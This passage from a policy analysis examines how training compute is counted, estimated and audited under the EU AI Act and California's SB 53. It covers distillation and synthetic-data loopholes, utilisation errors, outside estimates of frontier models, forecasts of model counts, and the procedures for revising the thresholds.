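The single-model view also makes a student model's status depend on who distilled it. An identical student that a rival trained from the same outputs would be a separate model, and the parent's compute would not count toward it. This makes some sense, since the parent's provider already has a risk-assessment process and the rival may not, but it would put two equally capable models under different rules. Until the Commission explains its view, a provider whose parent model is in the tier would be sensible to cover the student in the same assessment, since this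 adds little work for a company that has already tested the larger model.

### Moving compute off the books

The exclusions let a developer near 10^25 FLOP lower its total without using less compute, most simply by publishing its synthetic data. If the developer in the worked example posts its 10 trillion tokens online, the 8 × 10^24 FLOP spent on generating them no longer count, and the student's total falls from 1.04 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^24. The Commission's reason for the exclusion is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That hardly applies to the company that generated the data, which knows exactly what it is. The guidelines do not specify how accessible the data must be or by what date. Publishing the data also makes it available to competitors.

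Developers could also exploit the treatment of discarded work. Rejected samples count, but failed experiments in generating data do not, so a developer who generates ten batches and trains on the best one could describe the other nine as failed experiments. The Commission's example suggests that the nine count if the developer needed them to find the good batch, but only the developer's own records can show why it generated them. Similarly, red-teaming is exempt while it is purely diagnostic, but once the developer fine-tunes on the transcripts, they look like private synthetic data.

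Keeping the parent model private is potentially the most effective way to avoid the European threshold. The Act's duties apply to models on the Union market, so a company could train a parent with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, use it only internally and release only students, each trained with less than 10^25. If the students are separate models, the EU would never count the largest training run. This is harder in California, where a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model. The parent in this example would not count there either, however, because it is below California's 10^26 threshold.

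Erben and colleagues expect any definition of cumulative compute to encourage designs that comply technically but defeat its purpose. They suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. A distilled model would stand out in such a comparison even if its provider had counted every operation, because the reason to distil is to get more ability from less compute. The regulator would still need the provider's records to tell whether the count was complete.

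## How is the number of operations estimated, and how wrong can it be?

Developers normally estimate the number of operations in a training run from other records, because few of them count operations as they happen. The European Commission describes two methods, one based on the chips and how long they ran, the other on the model's design and the amount of data it processed. A provider may use any method as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 set their thresholds in "integer or floating-point operations" but give no method for estimating them.

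### Chips, hours and utilisation

The hardware method uses the chip formula from the opening section, C = N × L × H × U, where U is utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved. If a cluster mixes types of chip, the provider averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the operations for each period separately and adds the results.

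The Commission's annex works through eight models without naming them. Model H, a language model with one billion parameters, took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission puts the peak speed at 989 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) and assumes 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The annex gives the result as 6.5 × 10^23, apparently by dropping a digit.

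The hours come from the model's documentation, but the 50% is a guess. Chips spend time waiting for data from memory, and some calculations can't start until others finish. Over the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues consider normal, Model H's total ranges from 2.6 × 10^23 to 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so it stays above the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Model B, an image generator that took 200,000 hours on A100 chips, is closer to the threshold. Its total is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP at the Commission's assumed 300 TFLOP/s and 50% utilisation, and would fall below the threshold at any utilisation under 46%.

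"Utilisation" also has two meanings. Monitoring tools often report the share of time a chip (GPU) was doing any work. Erben and colleagues mean the arithmetic a chip completed as a share of what it could have done at peak speed. A chip can be busy 95% of the time but reach only 40% of its peak. The formula needs the lower figure, but the Commission asks only for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", which a provider could easily misread.

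### Passes through the network

The architecture method multiplies the number of passes a model makes over its training data by the operations in each pass. For large dense language models, this simplifies to the rule of thumb 6PD, or six operations per parameter for each training token. The Commission applies this rule to six of its eight examples. The rule fails when the number of operations per token is not close to six per parameter.

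Mixture-of-experts models are the most common exception. They divide much of the network into sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters but activates only 17 billion per token, so using the full number would overstate its compute by a factor of about 23. The Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, so providers of these models have to work out the operations in each pass themselves.

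**Long passages** add work that 6PD ignores, because a language model compares each token with the ones before it. In the standard transformer design, each layer has about 12 × d² parameters, where d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). These parameters require 24 × d² operations per token in the forward pass. In a passage of n tokens, comparing a token with an average of n/2 earlier ones adds about 2 × n × d operations. The omitted work is therefore about n ÷ (12 × d) of the work 6PD counts.

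Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so passages of 8,000 tokens add about 4% to the 6PD estimate and passages of 131,000 tokens add about 67%. Meta used the longer passages for only about 5% of training, so the overall addition is around 7%. Erben and colleagues report 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a detailed count and 3.8 × 10^25 from 6PD, which is also a difference of about 7%. A similar model trained only on the longer passages would use about 67% more compute than its developer reported, if the developer used 6PD.

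The Commission's advice on when to ignore this work seems to contain a mistake. It treats a model as large enough if it has well over one twelfth as many parameters as the context has tokens. Practically every language model passes that test, since one twelfth of a million-token context is only about 83,000. The one-twelfth figure makes sense for the model's width, as the derivation above shows. A provider that trains mainly on long passages shouldn't rely on the test as written.

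Image models often apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so the number of operations depends on the picture's size as well as the parameter count. This is one reason the hardware method is easier for a model like Model B.

The architecture method also gives reason to doubt the Commission's figure of 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP for Model H. With one billion parameters, the model would need about 110 trillion training tokens to reach that figure. No language model in the annex with a stated token count used more than 36 trillion. At 36 trillion, Model H would have used 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the Commission's figure. The annex gives no token count for Model H, so the discrepancy can't be settled. Probably either the utilisation was far below 50% or the 370,000 hours included work other than training this model.

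### Reinforcement learning and the Thomson calculation

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, applied the Commission's hardware method to a model that Thomson Reuters made by training Qwen3.5-397B further. They used Nvidia B200 chips throughout, with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and calculated each stage separately:

| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
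| Further pre-training | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 2.7 | 35% | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Scoring the attempts in stage 1 | 32 | 2.7 | 35% | 5.8 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Scoring the attempts in stage 2 | 32 | 5.7 | 56% | 2.0 × 10^22 |
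| **Total** | | | | **4.6 × 10^23** |

Assuming a flat 30% utilisation would have given a total of about 2.1 × 10^23 operations. Measuring each stage gave a total about 2.2 times higher. Chen and colleagues call the flat 30% "conservative", which is true as a claim about efficiency, but for a company checking whether it is below a legal threshold, the higher total is the cautious one.

Utilisation is hard to estimate in reinforcement learning. The model writes its attempts one token at a time, which tends to leave much of a chip's capacity for arithmetic idle, and chips may also wait for other machines to score the attempts. Chen and colleagues report utilisation of 35% for stage 1, with a spread of 16.5 percentage points either way, and 56% for stage 2, where the tasks were longer and more uniform, with a spread of 19.3 points. They measured these rates on a smaller model and assumed the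 large one had the same rates. If both rates were wrong by the full spread in the same direction, the total would change by about 16%.

The 85% for further pre-training is more doubtful, since it is far above the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider typical. Chen and colleagues may have measured the time the chips were busy instead of the share of peak speed. If the true share was 40%, the total falls by 29%, to about 3.3 × 10^23.

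Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is well below 10^25 operations and therefore outside the EU's systemic-risk tier. But their total covers only their own training. The Commission also counts the compute used to train any reused weights, and Chen and colleagues do not estimate how much Alibaba used to train the original model. That figure also affects whether Thomson Reuters counts as the provider of a new model, which depends on whether its training used more than a third of the original's compute. At 4.6 × 10^23 operations, it did so only if the original took less than about 1.4 × 10^24.

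### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the operations they complete per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that switches a cluster from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and runs it for the same time at the same utilisation, therefore roughly doubles the number it must report.

Erben and colleagues support this rule because a model trained with 32-bit arithmetic performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations, so the operation count is a better indicator of ability than the number of bits. Under the rule, H has to be the peak speed for the precision the developer used. Monitoring tools can't separate the work of two models that share a chip at different precisions, so Erben and colleagues would apply the peak speed of the lowest precision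 to all of it, which overestimates the total.

Training with 1-bit parameters makes operations harder to count. The BitNet design replaces most multiplications with additions and uses about 38 times less energy for the same step. Erben and colleagues suggest lowering the multiplier in 6PD from 6 to about 0.16 to reflect this. A run that comes to 6 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula would then come to 1.6 × 10^24, well below the European threshold. But the adjustment treats energy savings as a reduction in operations, which is hard to reconcile with counting all operations equally, because an addition that replaces a multiplication is still an operation.

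The American wording handles additions of whole numbers better, because they are integer operations and count in full. The EU threshold is in floating-point operations. The Commission says to count "all operations" equally, which suggests that it would include integer arithmetic, but the rest of the sentence mentions only floating-point precision.

### How far apart the methods are

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier work cited by Erben and colleagues found differences of at most about twofold, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

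| | Hardware method | Architecture method |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Chips, hours, peak speed, utilisation | Active parameters, tokens, passes per token |
| Separating stages or techniques | Difficult when they share chips | Possible, with a formula for each stage |
| Outside checks | Cloud records can confirm much of it | Requires design and data details that developers keep secret |
| Estimating before training | Requires a forecast of utilisation | Requires only the training plan |

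Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, covers every training technique and reveals less of a company's design. However, the method does not easily leave out the work that the Commission excludes. For example, a chip measurement would include recomputed activations and could overstate the total by a third. A developer may have to run excluded work on separate machines to keep it out of the estimate.

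They would also require providers to report both estimates and compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. The draft guidance in their annex instead uses the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. If a model comes to 1.2 × 10^25 by hardware and 8.5 × 10^24 by architecture, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25, above the EU line, and the harmonic mean is 9.95 × 10^24, below it. The Commission adopted neither mean and requires only one estimate.

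Comparing the two estimates is a useful check only if they are independent, which they may not be. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6P and dividing by the cluster's peak speed. When that utilisation is used in N × L × H × U, the peak speed cancels and leaves 6PD, so the two methods agree even if the developer has misstated the number of parameters. A regulator would need to ask how the provider measured U, or check whether the implied utilisation is plausible for that kind of training.

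### The 30% margin near a threshold

The Commission allows an error of up to 30% of the figure the provider reports, so the true total may be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 times that figure. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have taken 1.04 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and one reported at 1.4 × 10^25 could have taken 9.8 × 10^24, below it. An estimate that meets the Commission's standard shows which side of the threshold a model is on only if it is below about 7.7 × 10^24 or above about 1.43 × 10^25.

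Under this wording, a provider can also report up to 43% more than the true total, but no more than 23% less, and still be within the margin.

The margin sets how accurate the estimate must be. It does not move the threshold, because the Act's presumption depends on the compute a model actually used. Suppose a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith, and its final records show 1.1 × 10^25. The estimate met the standard, but the presumption still applies to the model, and the provider presumably has two weeks from learning this to notify the Commission. The guidelines do not say whether the provider would be penalised for the months before it learned this. A fine seems unlikely if it documented its assumptions, as the Commission asks.

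A provider that uses only one method may be off by more than 30%. If the two estimates differ by the average factor of 1.4 and the higher one is right, the true count is 40% above the lower estimate. The geometric mean would be within 18% of both. If the estimates differ by a factor of two, the true count could be 41% above even the geometric mean.

Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method matters little while the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth, and a twofold error equals six. This is a good reason not to worry about precision when identifying the leading models. It is less reassuring for a company whose model is close to the threshold, because whether it has to do the extra safety work depends on the estimate. California allows no margin of error, so a developer whose two estimates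 are 9 × 10^25 and 1.26 × 10^26 has to decide for itself which to believe.

### Checking a declared figure

A regulator can compare a provider's estimates with each other and with the rest of its documentation. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation, since estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two. A tolerance that wide would catch only careless misreporting. Because the provider supplies all the inputs, it could also understate both the tokens and the chip-hours so that the two estimates agree.

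The Act requires providers to document energy use, which offers a partial check on the estimate. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 6.9 million chip-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation would use about 4.8 million kilowatt-hours, before cooling. Over 90 days, that averages about 54,000 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly 15 times the daily figure *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. Energy records can show that a provider understated how many chips it ran or for how long, but they are much less useful for checking utilisation, the most uncertain part of the formula.

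Cloud companies' rental records are a more independent source. A regulator could use the number of chips and hours rented to calculate an upper limit on a customer's training compute. Erben and colleagues think this is technically feasible but see legal and practical obstacles. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the AI Act does not clearly allow the Commission to demand records from cloud companies. Some AI developers also own their data centres or belong to the same group as their cloud company. As a first step, Erben and colleagues suggest that AI providers voluntarily ask their cloud companies to confirm the figures.

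A counter inside the chip would make most of the estimating unnecessary. H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals for tamper-resistant versions, one of which would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Development would take between 18 months and four years, and the chips would need about another four years to become widespread.

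### Finding runs that nobody declared

A company that reports nothing leaves no figure to check, so regulators would have to look for the machines, the model or a witness. Erben and colleagues consider several approaches:

- **Identifying large cloud customers.** Cloud companies would verify who rents more than a set amount of compute, as banks do to prevent money laundering. A customer could split its training between several companies to stay below the limit.
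- **Mapping large clusters.** Regulators would track who owns enough chips to pass the threshold, using public announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy data. This is feasible while few companies own such clusters, but a cluster shows only that its owner could have trained a large model.
- **Working backwards from performance.** Regulators could extend the performance check described in the previous section to models with no declared figure, by using scaling laws to estimate compute from test scores.
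- **Protecting whistleblowers.** Employees know about training runs that leave no public trace. The Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive, and Erben and colleagues leave open whether employees need more protection.

Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power and network use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95% accuracy across ten model designs, in tests with no attempt to hide the training. Nobody has systematically tested this against developers who disguise training as something else, and accuracy drops when the training is spread over several cloud companies. Recognising that a cluster is training a model also does not show how many operations the training uses.

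### Estimates from outside

Most compute figures for closed models come from third parties, according to *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), because the best-known commercial developers do not publish their own. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a widely used database of these estimates, and Erben and colleagues took their 23 comparisons from it. When a developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, outsiders can multiply the two together and then by six (the 6PD formula), and may come within a few per cent of the true figure. Otherwise they usually have to combine a reported number of chips with typical values for the other inputs.

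GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. OpenAI reportedly trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips. With a peak of 312 TFLOP/s each, the cluster could perform 7.8 × 10^18 operations per second. The usual ranges for run length and utilisation that Erben and colleagues report give these totals:

| Assumption | Days | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 20% | 8.1 × 10^24 |
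| Middle | 90 | 40% | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| High | 120 | 60% | 4.9 × 10^25 |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, and the range includes the EU's 10^25 threshold. An error in the reported number of chips would widen the range. A good guess at the length of the run narrows it to a factor of three, and outsiders can often make one from news reports and release dates. Utilisation and the compute used after pre-training are harder to observe.

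An outside estimate of 6 × 10^25 would be good evidence that a model is above the European threshold of 10^25, since the estimate would have to be six times too high for the model to fall below it. It would be weak evidence of whether the model had passed California's threshold of 10^26. A regulator in either place could use such an estimate to decide which developers to question, but would need the developer's own records to establish that a model near the threshold had crossed it.

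## Does a fixed compute line still pick out the most capable models, and who can move it?

Outside estimates of training compute cannot settle borderline cases, but they allow a rough count of the models above each threshold. By that count, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers dozens of models, including some that are years behind the best. California's threshold of 10^26 covers only a handful that outsiders can document, and it may miss some of the strongest. Neither threshold has changed since lawmakers chose it. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, subject to a veto, while changing California's requires a new statute.

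### Thirty-three models, and two or three above 10^26

Epoch AI keeps a public list of models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It had 33 entries in late November 2026. Epoch's staff looked for candidates among recent releases from the big laboratories, high scorers on benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Where a developer had disclosed enough, they calculated training compute by the hardware or architecture method. Otherwise they inferred it from test scores, or judged from the model's quality and the developer's resources that it must have reached 10^25 FLOP.

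Of the 25 entries that have a figure, two are above 10^26 and the other 23 lie between the European and Californian thresholds. The table gives some examples, with Epoch's confidence rating for each.

| Model | Developer | Estimated FLOP | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
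| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | High precision |

The list omits xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI describes elsewhere as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Including Grok 4, three models have a figure above California's threshold of 10^26. Only the two xAI models are clearly above it, because the notes on the list give a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 for the third, Claude Opus 4.

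Eight entries have no compute figure, among them OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch cannot rule out that they are above it. The true number of models above the European line in mid-2025 could therefore have been over 50, not counting unannounced models.

Press summaries of these counts can be badly wrong. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) has the number of models trained with more than 10^25 operations rising from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. Developers did not train 18 such models in that time, so the jump must come from a change in what was counted. The same summary has frontier compute growing 44-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at fivefold a year since 2020. Any summary that lists no model above 10^26 operations is also out of date, since Grok-3 passed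 that mark in February 2025.

The bigger problem is that developers have published little about how they trained the models they released in 2026, and the list stops in mid-2025. In September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest run that Epoch knew of, 14 months after its release. If the fivefold trend had continued, the largest run by then would have been above 3 × 10^27 operations. Either the trend has slowed or companies no longer disclose enough for outsiders to see it, and outsiders can't tell which from the public record.

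### The forecasts, and whether they are holding up

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). They assumed the compute used for all AI work grows about fourfold a year, and that developers use 30% to 40% of it to train models they release. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

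Those proportions explain the shape of the forecast. In the historical data, models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. Since each of them also used ten times as much, there were about as many models in one tenfold band of size as in the next. Suppose the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute. The number of models within a factor of ten of it is then roughly

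N ≈ ln(10) ÷ s ≈ 2.3 ÷ s.

A share of 15% gives about 15 models, close to the 14 to 16 a year that Kumar and Manning forecast for this band. The number depends on how concentrated the industry is and hardly at all on how large training runs have become.

By contrast, the number of new models above a fixed line rises every year for as long as the largest training runs keep growing, wherever the law sets the line. When the largest run grows fivefold in a year, it rises by 0.7 of a tenfold band, and about ten more models are released above the line than in the year before. Ten new models above 10^26 in one year would become about 20 in the next and 30 in the one after.

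Fewer models than this will fall under the AI Act, because some will never be on the Union market. Kumar and Manning also doubted whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose models. The Commission has since included models that make images or video from text in its indicative criterion, which reduces that doubt. However, their data also miss some models, because they cover only "notable" ones, for example those with many citations, many users or a large budget. Such a data set misses more models as the largest training runs move further above a threshold.

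Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used similar data but built its forecast from investment, chip prices and the length of training runs. Its median forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and one or two companies keep spending at that level, gave about 10 models for 2027. An aggressive scenario, in which the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030, gave about 80. It counts each distinct training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built from it count as one. This is close to the Commission's rule that a provider's later training does not create a new model.

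By early December 2026, outsiders could estimate training compute above 10^26 operations for only three models, whereas even the conservative scenario forecast about ten by the start of 2027. The count stopped 18 months earlier, so the gap does not show that the forecast was too high, and the available hardware suggests it wasn't. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster that size performs 10^26 operations in about two days. Companies also use such machines for other work, including answering users, but a run above California's threshold is no longer a large commitment for the richest developers. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months.

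### The same compute buys more each year

Developers keep finding better training methods, cleaner data and more efficient model designs, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute over time. Models trained with compute at or just below a fixed threshold therefore get stronger every year.

Epoch AI's test of its method for estimating training compute gives some idea of how loosely compute already tracks capability. Its staff hid the known compute of several models, estimated it from their benchmark scores, and compared the results. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European line, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10^24 and scored like one trained with 4.6 × 10^24. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, by contrast, scored like a model trained with about two thirds of its actual compute. The estimates were off by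 a factor of 2.2 on average.

Epoch's compute estimate for Inflection-2.5, a 2024 chatbot model, rests partly on the assumption that a more capable model takes more compute, which a compute threshold also relies on. The developer claimed to have used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which works out at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU line. Epoch listed the model at 1.0 × 10^25 because it outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, which had taken that much. But improved methods would also produce a better model from less compute.

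OpenAI's GPT-5 is a more important case. Epoch AI has estimated that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about six months earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-4.5 as widely seen as disappointing. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations, as listed, then GPT-5 took fewer and fell below California's 10^26 threshold for a frontier model, although it was OpenAI's flagship. Both estimates are uncertain, and if GPT-4.5 actually took more than 10^26, GPT-5 could have too. Still, OpenAI appears to have made a better model with less compute, which weakens the case for a rule based on the assumption that better models take more.

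Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the general argument in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. As *Beyond Training* summarises her critique, the relation between training compute and risk is unstable, more compute does not always bring more risk, and thresholds ignore everything developers can do to improve a model after training. The evidence above supports her claim that the relation is unstable, but it gives less support to her claim that risk does not always rise with compute, because the scores in Epoch's check still rise with compute on average. A regulator also does not need a perfect ranking to choose which dozen developers to question first.

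Improvements after pre-training further widen the gap between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, cite estimates that such improvements can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26. Even the EU's cumulative count captures these improvements only through the compute they use, which can be small relative to the gain in capability.

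### Ability bought at the time of use

A user can also get better answers from a finished model by using more computation on each question, so that the model reasons at greater length or writes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* lists this among the ways to reach frontier ability below a threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a small model into a larger one. The EU's count covers some of the other methods because it includes the compute used to produce reused weights. Neither the EU's count nor California's can include computation done after training.

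The amounts involved are small compared with training. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 100 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that takes

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^6 = 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

An H100 at 40% of peak would finish in a little over half an hour, for about $1 at the 2024 rental price. Real costs are higher because generating text uses chips less efficiently than that, but someone who needs one dangerous answer could easily afford even ten times as much. A company serving millions of customers might not be able to afford the same hundredfold increase. The extra ability is therefore most affordable in the rare, high-stakes uses that worry regulators most.

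*Beyond Training* suggests that if a model answering in a single pass needs 10^26 operations of training to reach some capability, 10^24 might be enough for a model given enough computation at the time of use. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Repeated attempts help most when the right answer can be recognised, as with a program that either runs or fails, and much less when checking is as hard as solving. The objection to a fixed training threshold doesn't depend on the hundredfold figure, because training compute becomes a weaker guide to capability whenever computation at the time of use can replace a substantial share of it.

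### What the defenders answer

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems with thresholds but misjudges their purpose. If compute is only a first filter, the developer of an old model above the threshold just has to do some paperwork and run a test showing that the model is unremarkable. Even as algorithms improve, the biggest training runs should usually still produce the most capable models, because the largest developers adopt the better algorithms too.

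The "first filter" defence works better for models that the threshold catches wrongly than for those it misses. A filter that catches too much can be followed by tests, and the EU lets providers contest the presumption. A model below the line gets no tests unless someone looks for it. The European Commission can designate such a model, but SB 53 gives California no equivalent power, so the defence is much stronger for the EU's rule.

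*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model of proteins, even though it took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. The paper bases this partly on the unusual kind of data the model takes in and produces. ESM3's developer could object that a protein model is not general-purpose, though the Commission could still find ESM3 general enough. Executive Order 14110 would have covered ESM3 more simply, because its separate threshold for biological models was 10^23.

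Replacing compute with a test score would create other problems. Benchmark scores flatten as models approach the maximum, which is why Epoch AI fits S-shaped curves to them. Near the maximum, two models may differ by only a point even if one took several times as much compute, so scores there are a poor guide to which is stronger. A company that wants to avoid regulation could also easily get a low score by testing its model carelessly.

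A fixed benchmark score would also go out of date. The top score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ordinary models would pass a threshold set at today's best score in a year or two. Benchmarks are still useful as a second measure, but they do not remove the need for a procedure to update the threshold.

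### Who can move each figure

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act when technology changes, for example through better algorithms or more efficient hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act includes no formula for doing so. The Commission must first consult national experts. Under Article 97, Parliament or the Council can then block the delegated act within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The process does not require a new law, and a determined Commission could finish it in well under a year.

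Governments and researchers have been asking for a change to the EU threshold since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The French company Mistral has two models on Epoch's list, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and both would fall below a threshold of 10^26. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has campaigned for stronger safety rules, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law.

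It kept them separate, and the Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold. (The footnotes to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) date Parliament's vote to 16 June and the Council's to 29 June, but Parliament's research service gives an adoption date of 29 May.) The amendments reproduced in *AI Act Documents* give the Commission a deadline of 2 August 2027 for delegated acts on some high-risk systems, but Article 51 sets no date for reviewing the compute threshold.

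LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission put the review on its list of priorities for 2026, relying on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. The same list lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk. Those criteria could make the presumption less dependent on compute, so postponing them means it will depend mainly on the operation count for longer. In April 2026, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

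The Commission does not appear to have adopted a new threshold by early December 2026. A finished delegated act would be hard to miss because it must go to Parliament and the Council before it takes effect, but a draft still inside the Commission could easily go unnoticed.

California reviews its definitions more regularly but takes longer to change them. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department cannot change them itself. The legislature has to pass a bill, and the governor has to sign it or at least not veto it. An ordinary Californian statute takes effect on 1 January of the following year, so a change recommended at the start of 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. If training compute kept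 growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would grow fivefold in that time.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could change the figure | The Commission, by delegated act | The legislature and governor, by statute | The Secretary of Commerce, by technical criteria |
| Scheduled review | None for the compute threshold | Yearly recommendations from 2027 | Regular updates, with no set interval |
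| Who could stop a change | Parliament or the Council | Either chamber, or the governor | The President |
| Change made | None known by early December 2026 | None | None before the order's revocation |

### Which way should the line move?

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify models with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, should fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that ability. For example, if the ability needed 10^26 operations in 2023 and the requirement halved every year, it would need 1.25 × 10^25 by 2026. A threshold meant to identify the leading models should rise with the largest training runs.

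The European definition mostly supports raising the compute threshold, because its standard moves with the most advanced models. California defines catastrophic risk by fixed criteria for deaths, damage and weapons, which would support a lower threshold as algorithms improve. In both places there is political pressure against lowering the threshold, because the law would then cover more companies.

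Heim and Koessler give further reasons to raise or lower the line. A regulator should raise it if tests show that the models just above it pose little risk, or if cheaper chips bring small developers into a system meant for large ones. Renting the compute for 10^26 operations cost about $125 million in 2024. If rents follow the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports for new chips, that cost would fall to about $56 million after two years. The right level also depends on how many people are willing to misuse AI and how well society can absorb attacks and failures. Neither factor depends on how fast compute grows, so no formula based on that growth can settle the right level.

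*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. On Epoch's figures, that would remove 23 of the 25 models with an estimate from the tier. The EU's threshold would then match California's, although the two would still count synthetic data and distillation differently. But if compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 17 months, so without periodic review many models would soon be above the threshold again. Designation would also matter more, because GPT-5 and other models between 10^25 and 10^26 would no longer carry the presumption. An amending act would have to say what happens to models already in the tier.

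The Commission could index the threshold to a trend by publishing a schedule that raises it every year. Companies planning a run two years ahead would then know its threshold, which is the main advantage. But the schedule would drift from actual growth in compute, which Epoch estimates at fourfold to sixfold a year. If the threshold rose fivefold a year while the largest runs grew fourfold, after three years it would be almost twice as high relative to those runs, and the law would miss models it was meant to catch. SB 1047's test of training cost would have acted as a cruder index.

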